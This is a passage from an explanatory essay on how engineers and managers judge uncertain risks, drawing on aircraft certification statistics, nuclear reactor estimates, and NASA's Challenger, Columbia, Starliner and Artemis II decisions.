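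Vaughan compares air traffic control with NASA, whose launch of the shuttle Challenger she had studied earlier. Both were short of money and under pressure to keep to a schedule, but only NASA had repeated catastrophes. She attributes much of the difference to the way controllers and managers at every level argue openly and negotiate. But the shuttle was also experimental, while airliners are a standard technology. Many times a day, controllers find out within minutes whether a decision worked, while NASA's engineers had to wait for the next flight. Controllers also have a union, which makes it easier to contradict a manager. A comparison of two organisations can't separate these explanations.

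### How far the findings reach

Hayes studied three organisations, and Vaughan's control facilities were all in one region of the United States. One well-documented case is enough to refute the refinery executive, since the weld decision mattered and no procedure covered it. More evidence is needed to show that drawing lines in the sand makes a plant safer. Hayes treats her three sites as high reliability organisations, and we don't know whether managers at plants with poor records would describe their decisions the same way. If they did, the practice couldn't explain the difference in safety.

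The managers were also describing their own decisions. People are likely to remember a shutdown they are proud of better than a night when they let a problem continue and no harm followed. They may also remember a vague unease as a clear limit they had set in advance. Hayes's observations and documents provide some check on this, though probably not for a decision as rare as the one about the weld.

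Hayes makes a mainly practical proposal that could also provide better evidence. She suggests turning the line in the sand into a formal procedure for managers to follow when deciding what to do in an abnormal situation. The procedure would prescribe the process but leave the limit to the manager. She compares it to job safety analysis, in which workers break a task into steps and identify the hazards of each, and to a permit to work, a written authorisation that lists the precautions for a dangerous job. The procedure would make explicit that operational managers have to make these decisions, help them decide well and let auditors examine what they did.

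For the vibrating pump, the record might give the reading at which the shift will stop, the barriers still working and the name of the person who set the limit. The next shift would keep that limit instead of starting again, and anyone who wanted to change it would have to write down why. Managers might fill in the form after making up their minds, or choose limits so generous that the plant was unlikely to reach them. But even imperfect records would show how often managers set a limit, how often the plant reached it, and whether they then shut down.

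## Service experience and judgement in aircraft certification

Before a new airliner carries its first passenger, the engineers who certify it have to judge how a whole fleet will behave over decades. They can't check their conclusions as directly as a shift manager who doubts a standby pump and can send someone to start it. Airliners crash rarely enough to suggest that most designs come close to the one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) target for each catastrophic failure, but no test programme could have shown this in advance.

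### What the manufacturer has to show

The target applies to each "failure condition", which is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, regardless of the combination of faults that causes it. Regulators call a failure this rare "extremely improbable". The European wording, reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), is that such a failure is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

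The severity rating determines how much analysis a condition needs. A short written argument may be enough for a minor condition, while a catastrophic one usually needs a fault tree and a calculation. The design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be. Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, manufacturers also had to assume further failures on the same flight unless the combination was extremely improbable.

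In some cases the FAA does not require a probability estimate. Its current guidance exempts certain evacuation equipment because so many things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of one. It instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

### Three billion hours without a failure

If a failure occurs at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). When none has been seen, statisticians usually set the upper bound on λ at the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour.

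| Experience without a failure, at 3,000 hours per aircraft a year | Flight hours | Upper bound on the rate, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 aircraft for 1 year | 3,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 aircraft for 1 year | 3 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 aircraft for 10 years | 30 million | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 aircraft for 1,000 years | 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

A single test rig running continuously would need more than 340,000 years to show that a failure condition meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Ten years of service in a large fleet without a crash caused by system failure could show that such crashes happen less than once in ten million hours, the overall goal from which British regulators derived the 10⁻⁹ figure. But that record can't show that any particular failure condition meets its own limit, and airlines would have to carry passengers for those ten years before the evidence was available.

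Engineers arrive at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ by testing parts whose failure rates are high enough to measure, then multiplying those rates. If each of two pumps has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance of losing both is one in 100 million, provided the failures are independent, which they often aren't. The sociologist John Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that takes a bird into one engine is more likely to take one into the other. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Java, though the crew restarted them.

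Even a test of one engine depends on judgement. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes how the FAA had testers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine at 200 knots. The airline pilots' association objected that aircraft often hit birds at higher speeds. The FAA replied that 200 knots was the harsher test, because a fan blade cuts off a larger slice of bird at that speed and is under more stress. Each test can wreck an expensive engine, so trying every speed to settle the disagreement was impractical.

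### Software

Duplicating software gives little protection against design mistakes, because every copy contains the same ones. In 1993 Strigini and Bev Littlewood, a colleague at City University in London, examined how much confidence a period of failure-free running can justify. If we treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, the chance of running another t hours without a failure, after t₀ hours without one, is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of a thousand more is therefore one half, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million.

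Anyone who claims more than this needs strong evidence from another source. Littlewood and Strigini considered a good development process, experience with similar programs, several versions written by separate teams, and mathematical proof. They concluded that none of these could close a gap this large.

Experts can't close this gap either. Strigini later argued that an engineer who predicts less than one failure in a billion hours would need to have seen a number of similar products convincingly achieve that rate. He would be more inclined to trust an expert who predicts that a product will fall short, since that expert may well have seen projects fail in this way.

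Assessors therefore look largely at how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. The computer scientist John Rushby, whom Downer quotes, describes this as looking at "how hard we tried" because we can't measure how well we have done. Careful work probably reduces mistakes, but nobody knows how to convert care into a failure rate.

### What the service record contributes

Downer argues that airliners have a good record because new models differ little from earlier ones. In effect, regulators look at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes won't make things worse, and expect about the same result. In his view, their confidence comes from this service experience, although it is credited to the formal calculations.

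Relying on service experience works only if designs change slowly. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. Manufacturers also study failures closely and keep what they learn. After De Havilland Comets broke up in flight in the 1950s, investigators found that the metal had fatigued at the corners of openings in the cabin, which pressure tests had failed to reveal, and designers rounded off their windows. Boeing collects such lessons in *Design Objectives and Criteria*, a volume its engineers consult when planning a new airliner. A lesson about one arrangement of rivets is useful only while engineers keep using that arrangement. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they have much less chance to build up such a record.

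In 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737. The metal had fatigued around the rivets, partly because of manufacturing flaws and salty, humid air. Downer (2010) uses the case in *Anatomy of a disaster* to argue that some accidents come from mistaken engineering beliefs that nobody could have been expected to correct beforehand. He may be too lenient on the people involved, because the official investigation blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage. In either case, service experience exposed the weakness.

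Concorde is Downer's example of what happens when designers abandon the familiar pattern. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash, in July 2000. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence for this, but an airliner averaging one fatal crash per million flights would have had only about a 5 percent chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights. Before the accident, Concorde had never had a fatal crash, but by the 3/n rule, 50,000 flights without one exclude only a rate worse than about one in 17,000.

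The Boeing 787's battery failures support Downer more strongly. Boeing had calculated that its new lithium-ion batteries would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft emitted smoke, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Boeing's engineers had followed the usual methods but had no long record of such batteries in airliners to check their estimate against.

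The calculations are still useful. They can show where an aircraft needs a second pump, so they helped shape the aircraft that have the good service record. Design is also only part of safety. Of 120 major accidents with known causes between 1982 and 1991, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, attributed 12.5 percent to the aircraft's design or systems and 72 percent to human error.

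Experts must also judge which past service records apply to a new design. Downer considers composites proven by the time they reached airliners, but he acknowledges research by Slayton and Spinardi showing that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as radical. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) extends his argument about the limits of tests and models to other technologies that can fail catastrophically.

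### Judging the engineers

The people best placed to judge whether a new design resembles an old one usually work for the manufacturer. Company units now do much of the compliance checking on the FAA's behalf. Long before these units existed, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to do it, typically people with 15 to 20 years' experience. Congress first authorised the practice in the 1920s.

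The FAA delegated more certification work to designees as aircraft became more complicated. According to GAO figures that Downer cites, the FAA's two main certification branches had about three designees for each of their own certification staff in 1980, and eleven in 1992. By 1993 designees were doing between 90 and 95 percent of all regulatory activities. An internal FAA review in 1989 had found that its staff didn't know the 747-400's flight management system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements. The FAA delegated most in advanced computing and least in familiar fields such as aircraft structures. It therefore depended most on the manufacturer's judgement where there was the least service experience to check that judgement against.

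Downer concludes that the FAA has turned a technical question into a social one. It can't assess every component itself, so it assesses whether the people who do so are competent and honest. In 1998 a National Research Council committee recommended that the FAA go further and focus its engineering effort on the quality of manufacturers' design teams instead of on finding problems in particular designs.

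The obvious objection is that the manufacturer pays these engineers. Successive official reviews have largely dismissed it on the grounds that crashes ruin manufacturers. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, few bought its successor, and McDonnell Douglas eventually merged with Boeing. But a late certificate costs a company money immediately, while a crash may not do so until years later, a problem that came up again with the 737 MAX. The reviewers' stronger argument is that nobody else knows enough to do the work.

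### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

Approval for twin-engine aircraft to fly over oceans draws on both service experience and judgement. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) gives the basic limit as 60 minutes from an adequate airport at the speed the aircraft can maintain on one engine. The FAA began letting airlines exceed this limit in 1985 (FAA, 2003), under a programme known as ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". It added the programme to its regulations in 2007.

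The design rules, in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, offer several routes to approval. The older one relies on service experience. Aircraft with the same combination of airframe and engine must first accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours worldwide, though the FAA may accept fewer if, for example, the manufacturer has relevant experience with another aircraft. The rate at which engines shut down in flight must also be low enough:

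| Longest diversion to an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with a list of fixes to bring it down to 0.02 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 |

The manufacturer has to list every shutdown with its circumstances and cause and, unless the rate is already low enough, show that it has an effective fix. It doesn't need a fix if it can't find the cause or if no fix is technically feasible. After approval, the world fleet's shutdown rate must stay within similar limits, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

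These rates are high enough to measure. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, a fleet would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. The rates can also be used in a rough calculation to check against the one-in-a-billion target. At the strictest rate, 0.01 per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of the two engines fails is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 10⁻⁵. The product is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, just under the 10⁻⁹ limit. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the result is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is over the limit, but the calculation assumes that the first engine always fails at the farthest point from an airport. The shutdown rate comes from service experience, but the assumption that the two engines fail independently is still a judgement.

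Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 across oceans from its first day in service, before it had a service record. In May 1995 the FAA approved it for 180-minute diversions, when it had not yet carried a paying passenger. The same general approach is now in the regulations as the "Early ETOPS" method.

Under this method, the manufacturer identifies relevant problems on its earlier aircraft and shows what it has done to prevent each one on the new aircraft. It tests any technology that is new to it, runs the engine installation on a test stand, and then takes it apart to look for damage. It also flies the aircraft on maximum-length diversions with one engine shut down, and tracks every problem until it is resolved. If the manufacturer uses analysis to show that the engines will be reliable enough, it must aim for the same 0.02 or 0.01 as under the older method.

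The tests are far too short to demonstrate those rates. A third route, which combines the two methods, requires at least 15,000 engine-hours in service. Even with no shutdowns in that time, the upper bound on the shutdown rate would be 0.2 per 1,000 hours, ten times the limit for 180 minutes. The FAA instead asks whether the types and frequency of failures during flight testing match what it would expect of aircraft that already have ETOPS approval. Early approval therefore still depends on service experience, but from other aircraft, and engineers have to judge whether it applies and whether the fixes will work.

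The judgement seems to have been sound for the 777. Defense Daily reported that some 777 flights were later approved for 207-minute diversions, and that the fleet had demonstrated a shutdown rate of 0.01 in recent years, or about one shutdown in 6,200 eight-hour flights. But in January 2008, ice in the fuel system starved both engines of a British Airways 777 within seconds of each other as it approached Heathrow. The aircraft landed short of the runway, and everyone survived. A calculation that treated the two engines as independent would have put the probability of this close to zero, and more than a decade of service had not revealed the danger. Rolls-Royce then redesigned the part where the ice had collected.

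### Reactors without a comparable record

Nuclear engineers use similar calculations but can't check them against a fleet of near-identical machines. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) argue that the calculated accident rates for reactors therefore deserve much less trust. Westinghouse calculated that the core of its AP1000 reactor would melt about once in 2.4 million years of operation. By the 3/n rule, confirming this would take about 7 million reactor-years without a melt. Even if all of the world's roughly 400 reactors before the 2011 Fukushima accident had been AP1000s, they would have needed about 18,000 years to accumulate that much experience.

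Reactors differ greatly, even within one type. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, many nuclear experts said that the designs of the reactors there had little relevance to plants elsewhere. Downer replies that the years when reactors of those designs ran without accidents must then be equally irrelevant.

Downer and Ramana illustrate this with a dispute over the AP1000's shield building, which protects the reactor and supports its emergency cooling water. John Ma, a structural engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), objected to the steel-and-concrete modules in its walls. One kind of module had proved too brittle in a test that Westinghouse and the NRC had agreed to use. Westinghouse's facilities couldn't perform another test, so the company used computer simulations. The NRC argued that the failed test wasn't intended for such a new kind of module. Ma thought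 the novelty called for more caution, but the NRC approved the design. Aircraft certifiers would have asked how similar structures had held up in service, but there was too little service experience for the NRC to do the same.

Downer and Ramana go further and suspect that reactors are less safe than the calculations indicate, because the designers probably also missed any flaw that the analysts missed. Past accidents are consistent with this suspicion. Ramana has put the historical rate of serious meltdowns at about one in 3,000 reactor-years, though that figure comes mostly from older designs and we can't infer the rate for a new design from it.

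Collins (2022), an engineer who spent his career in the British nuclear industry, agrees with Downer in *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* that nobody can calculate a rate as low as one in a million per reactor-year, mainly because nobody can list every way an accident might happen. He guesses that calculations stop being trustworthy at around one in 10,000. He still defends risk assessment as a way of finding weak points, since it can show that a plant needs another pump or valve. He also objects to singling out nuclear power, because every dam or bridge that collapsed had passed somebody's assessment too.

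Collins rejects the usual division between numerical arguments and arguments from judgement because engineers use judgement when they choose the assumptions. He writes that a numerical result lets more senior people avoid examining those choices. Downer and Ramana report that leading risk experts are similarly modest about numerical risk analysis in private and prefer to use it to compare designs. This is a good defence of the analysis when both designs are familiar, because whatever the analysts have left out probably affects both. It is weaker when one design is new, as with the AP1000's cooling system, since analysts are more likely to have missed something in it.

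Devanney, who supports nuclear power, thinks the NRC should copy the FAA and require pass-or-fail tests of full-scale prototypes. Such tests could well have settled some of Ma's questions about the walls. But they couldn't confirm a rate of one in 2.4 million years, just as flight tests can't confirm a rate of one in a billion hours.

The practical disagreement is about how to use a meltdown probability that nobody can check. Downer and Ramana want governments to reconsider evacuation plans and the siting of reactors near cities, both of which now rely on meltdowns being too improbable to plan for. Collins's own estimate supports them. If calculations are trustworthy only down to one in 10,000 per reactor-year, they can't rule out a meltdown about every 25 years among 400 reactors.

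## Launch and return decisions in human spaceflight

NASA's Space Shuttle flew only 135 times in 30 years, so its managers never had a service record like an airliner's. They made a new release decision before every launch, usually knowing that some part had not worked as expected on an earlier flight. Bringing a crew home is also a release decision, and NASA can put it off only while the crew has somewhere safe to wait.

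### The flight readiness review

NASA makes these decisions in a flight readiness review, a series of meetings in which each organisation certifies its own part of the mission. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) covers spacecraft that companies build and operate for the agency, such as SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Boeing's Starliner. The company certifies that it built and tested the vehicle as approved, that its staff are ready and that the mission stays within the vehicle's certified limits. NASA's offices check the evidence, looking most closely at systems that are new, complex or have failed before, and sign statements about their own areas. The manager of the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office responsible for these flights, chairs the first review. The head of space operations at headquarters chairs the second and gives final approval.

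A launch can go ahead despite an anomaly, but the reviewers must first confirm that engineers have identified and credibly assessed it, and that managers have either reduced the risk or accepted what remains. If unfinished work prevents an office from signing one of its statements, the office files an exception giving the risk and an expected completion date. The chair can close the exception by accepting the risk, normally for that mission only.

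At the end, the chair polls the board. Members speak for their own areas, but under the plan they should also use their experience to judge whether the board has explored problems in other areas thoroughly. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. The chair must take a dissent to higher management, where both sides present the facts they agree on and their separate positions. The dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator, who runs NASA. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (Leitner, 2023) explains that three "technical authorities", for engineering, safety and health, guide dissents through this process and answer to the Administrator separately from the programme's managers.

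NASA created the technical authorities after losing two Shuttles. Its safety chief, Russ DeLoach, recalled in SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions* that programme managers had previously made launch and return decisions almost alone. The early Shuttle reviews were still demanding. They had four levels, and Vaughan found that about 150 people took part in the one at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster rockets. But engineers fixed the problems that reviewers found before moving up a level, so each new group saw a stronger case for the original conclusion. The reviews rarely delayed a launch for a technical problem.

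### Damage that became acceptable

Each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, which workers joined before launch. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each of these "field joints" against hot gas. Engineers expected no damage to the rings but found some after a flight in 1981. They thought they had fixed the cause, and the next flight had no damage. When the damage recurred, they tested how much material a ring could lose and still seal, and concluded that the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed.

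Over the next few years they accepted more and more damage, each time using more sophisticated tests to justify the decision. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found that the joint wasn't behaving as designed, analysed the deviation, reclassified it as acceptable, and then used that conclusion as the starting point for the next flight.

The backup was less reliable than this reasoning assumed. Ignition made the joint flex, which could open a gap at the secondary ring. The two failures also weren't independent, since gas that got past the primary ring attacked the secondary. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, written after the Challenger accident, notes that NASA's failure analysis had officially stopped counting the secondary ring as a backup. Managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, kept treating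 it as one because it had sealed on flights when the primary failed. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer warned that if a field joint's primary ring failed, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that confidence in the secondary ring contributed to the decision to launch.

The worst damage until then had followed the coldest launch, in January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C). A later readiness review recorded that low temperature had made "blow-by" (hot gas getting past a ring) more likely.

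### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was 31°F (−1°C). Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait. The company had never before recommended against a launch, and NASA normally settled such questions face to face about two weeks ahead. This time 34 people at three sites discussed it by telephone, starting at 8.15 p.m. They hoped to finish before 12.30 a.m., when the ground crew would start loading fuel that would be expensive to remove.

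Thiokol's engineers divided up the charts and prepared them in a hurry. Some wrote the final recommendation before seeing their colleagues' data, and the group never went through the full set together. They recommended not launching below 53°F, but some of their charts contradicted that limit.

One plot showed the number of damaged O-rings against temperature for the flights that had damage. The points formed a rough U, with damage on warm flights as well as cold ones, and the group concluded that the flight history gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

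Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that the primary ring would seal more slowly in the cold because cold rubber is harder. An earlier assessment had rated the secondary ring's chance of failing as low in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition but high after 0.33 seconds. A slow primary ring could therefore let gas through just as its backup, the secondary ring, was becoming unreliable. When managers asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't. He later testified that he had known only that the conditions were moving "away from goodness".

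Marshall's managers attacked the analysis, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers or any new data. When Marshall asked if anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. Some people at the other sites agreed with Thiokol's engineers and were preparing to cancel the launch, but the engineers didn't know this, and the people at those sites didn't know that the engineers still objected.

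In its fax to NASA, Thiokol called the temperature data inconclusive but repeated that colder O-rings would be harder and slower to seal. The next morning, hot gas leaked through a joint in the right booster. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

### The flights missing from the plot

The plot left out every flight without damage, because the people preparing it thought those flights contributed no information about temperature. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 earlier flights with usable records:

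| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

The original plot included only damaged flights, so it could compare the amount of damage but not show how often flights at each temperature escaped it. Adding the undamaged flights makes the pattern clear. The four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones, which would happen only about once in 250 times if temperature made no difference.

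The incomplete plot was misleading partly by chance. In the teaching note *Challenger*, Cherry wonders what people would have concluded if the warmest flight with ring damage had damaged one ring instead of two. The points might then have sloped downwards, and the same flawed method could have led to the right answer.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the complete data to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F and would have been about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F (16°C).

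The National Academies did a similar calculation, intended only as an illustration, that makes the steps easier to follow. Let p be the chance that hot gas erodes the primary ring in one joint at a temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit. Fitting a curve to data from the earlier flights gives roughly ln(p/(1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t, so p is about 95 percent at 31°F and 13 percent at 60°F. On earlier flights, gas got past 7 of 24 eroded primary rings and eroded the secondary ring in two of those seven.

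The last step is the chance that an eroded secondary ring fails completely. None had ever done so, so the flight data couldn't supply a figure and somebody had to judge it. Multiplying these numbers together for all six field joints, and treating the joints as independent, gives:

| Assumed chance that an eroded secondary ring fails | Catastrophe at 31°F | Catastrophe at 60°F |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.7% |
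| 30% | 13% | 2% |
| 100% | 39% | 6% |

The middle row happens to match the published estimates. The risk at 31°F depends heavily on the assumption, but waiting for warmer weather cuts that risk by a factor of six or seven in every row. The engineers could have made a strong case for delay without knowing the absolute risk.

The calculation extrapolates beyond the data, since 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any previous launch. Its 90 percent confidence interval for primary erosion is wide, from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. But the lack of experience with launches near that temperature was itself a reason to wait.

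The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that a careful look at the flight history would have revealed the link between cold and O-ring damage. It is less clear whether the engineer Roger Boisjoly could have done this in an evening. Wujek (1995), a teaching case, reports Boisjoly's statement that the O-ring data used in the case weren't available before the accident.

### Normal procedure or schedule pressure

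Vaughan went through the engineering records and more than 9,000 pages of interviews in the National Archives, and concluded that Marshall's managers believed the joint was safe because years of official analysis had supported that view. The usual explanation at the time was that they knew the launch was risky but gave in to schedule pressure and broke safety rules. She thinks they followed the usual rules, which required quantitative support for a launch recommendation, and Thiokol's charts were inconsistent.

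Two facts are better explained by her account than by one that blames reckless managers. Engineers, including some who later objected, had long accepted the damage and approved flight after flight through the proper channels, without the pressure of a late-night argument. Marshall's managers had also passed earlier recommendations against launch to their superiors.

But there is also good evidence of pressure, much of it in Vaughan's own work. NASA had won funding for the Shuttle by promising Congress that frequent flights would nearly pay for it. It would not delay a launch unless the data clearly showed a serious danger. A 53°F limit would have held up many later launches, and one Marshall manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. During the private discussion, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management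 hat. Four managers then changed their recommendation with no new evidence about the rings.

Vaughan better explains why people thought the damage was acceptable, while the schedule helps explain why the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. If the default had been to wait, the same muddled charts would have stopped the launch. We can't tell from a single accident how much each influence mattered, but they need different remedies. Giving managers more time wouldn't have corrected their belief in the secondary ring, and re-examining that belief would still have left the engineers having to prove the launch unsafe.

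### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, asked people at NASA how likely a Shuttle was to be lost on a flight. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance at about one in 100 and managers at about one in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

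NASA analysts later applied the Shuttle's final risk model to its early flights and got a chance of roughly one in ten. Challenger's last launch was the programme's twenty-fifth, so we can ask how surprising the first 24 successes were under each estimate:

| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Managers in 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
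| Engineers in 1986 | 1 in 100 | 79% |
| NASA's retrospective estimate for early flights | About 1 in 10 | 8% |

By the 3/n rule, 24 successes rule out only a risk worse than about one in eight, so the flight record couldn't settle the dispute between the managers and the engineers. Evidence from other rockets could have helped. The National Academies put the long-run failure rate of mature solid rocket motors at one in 50, or one in 25 for a vehicle with two. Anyone who believed the risk was one in 100,000 needed a very good reason to think the Shuttle's boosters were thousands of times less likely to fail.

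NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, about one in 68, which is close to the engineers' figure. If the retrospective estimate is right, even the engineers were too optimistic about the Shuttle they had in 1986. The later analysts had the advantage of knowing about dangers that earlier flights and two accidents had revealed.

### Columbia and the next dissent

NASA redesigned the booster joint, and it didn't cause another accident. In 2003, foam from Columbia's fuel tank hit the left wing during launch, and the Shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing seven more astronauts. Foam had struck Shuttles many times before, but the damage had been minor, so NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the wing. Mission managers refused, partly because the requests hadn't followed the proper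 reporting line.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. The agency had remembered the O-ring failure but hadn't applied its lesson to foam, and worried engineers still couldn't get their concerns properly examined. After the loss of Columbia, NASA set up the technical authorities.

*Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) describes how NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, declined to approve a launch of Discovery in 2006 because they were worried about foam over some metal fittings on the tank. Engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning that they expected it to cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. Discovery flew anyway, the first time a Shuttle had flown with a risk formally classed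 as unacceptable.

The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard the arguments and decided to launch. He thought the rating was too pessimistic, and the crew of a damaged Shuttle could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. He also said openly that NASA had to finish building the station before the Shuttle retired in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese wrote "no-go" on the certificate by hand, but added that they wouldn't appeal because the danger was to the vehicle rather than the crew. O'Connor had voted no partly to make sure the decision went to the Administrator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

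Discovery's safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right about the foam. The rescue plan also had a weakness, since the second Shuttle would have had the same tank design. But this time the person accepting the risk had heard directly from the people who objected, and he gave schedule pressure as one of his reasons.

### Starliner's empty return

Boeing's Starliner had thruster trouble on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Investigators often applied a fix without finding the root cause, or accepted the problem as unexplained. Tests before the first flight had indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk and launched two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024.

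Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the space station, and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and ground controllers got four of them working again and docked. Engineers spent weeks studying flight data and testing thrusters on the ground, but they couldn't predict with enough confidence how the thrusters would behave on the way home. On 24 August, NASA (2024) announced that Starliner would return empty. Wilmore and Williams stayed on the station and came back in a Crew Dragon the following March.

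The Shuttle losses were on people's minds. Bill Nelson, then NASA's Administrator, linked the decision to a culture in which people had failed to bring forward information about those flights, SpacePolicyOnline reported. DeLoach said he was "hyper-focused" on preventing "organizational silence". When officials discussed the debate publicly, nobody had filed a formal dissent because there was no decision yet to dissent from. DeLoach recalled in The Space Review that most people wanted more work done. The final decision was unanimous.

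NASA also had a safe alternative, because the crew could stay on the station and travel home in another company's spacecraft. Doubt about the thrusters was therefore enough to justify keeping the crew off Starliner. Challenger's managers had an even simpler alternative, waiting for warmer weather, but they wanted proof of danger before they would delay the launch.

Starliner landed safely in September. A crew aboard would probably have survived, but as with the reactor that Hayes's shift manager shut down, the outcome is a poor guide to whether the decision was right. During the descent another thruster failed, this one in the crew capsule. That left only one thruster to control rotation about one axis, and losing it would have killed any crew on board.

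The investigation NASA released in February 2026 was much less flattering than its 2024 account. It drew on 66 interviews, and The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes people who remembered yelling in meetings and said that raising an opposing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, had said in 2024 that he wouldn't call the debate heated. Some interviewees also felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same burden of proof in 1986.

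The investigators found that managers had accepted the thruster risk before launch without resolving the overheating problem, and had misjudged how serious it was. One root cause was NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which left its engineers knowing too little about the vehicle to judge it properly. Another was the programme's wish to have two successful suppliers. Schedule pressure also contributed, as the team was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, blamed the repeated launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

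It was also unclear who was in charge. Under the 2021 plan, Boeing chaired the team that managed the flight from day to day, while NASA kept the power to accept any extra risk to the crew. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that overlapping roles at NASA and Boeing confused decision-making. NASA's outside safety panel thought declaring a mishap soon after docking would have clarified who had to decide about the return. NASA did not declare one until 2026, which also put the flight into its mishap records.

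Isaacman was criticising decisions made under his predecessor, but the investigators had finished their report before he took office. They interviewed people after everyone knew about the failures, and hindsight may have made earlier warnings seem clearer than they were. Still, the thruster problems on the two test flights were on record. Memory of the Shuttle losses helped people to be careful about the return, when the danger was obvious and the whole agency was watching, but did much less to stop them from accepting a recurring fault before launch.

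### Artemis II's heat shield

Before Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972, NASA faced another known fault, this time in the Orion capsule's heat shield. On the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022, charred material had broken off the shield in more than 100 places. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then descended again, so the shield went through two periods of intense heating. After extensive ground tests, NASA concluded that the shield's material hadn't let enough gas escape, so gas had built up inside between the two periods and cracked it.

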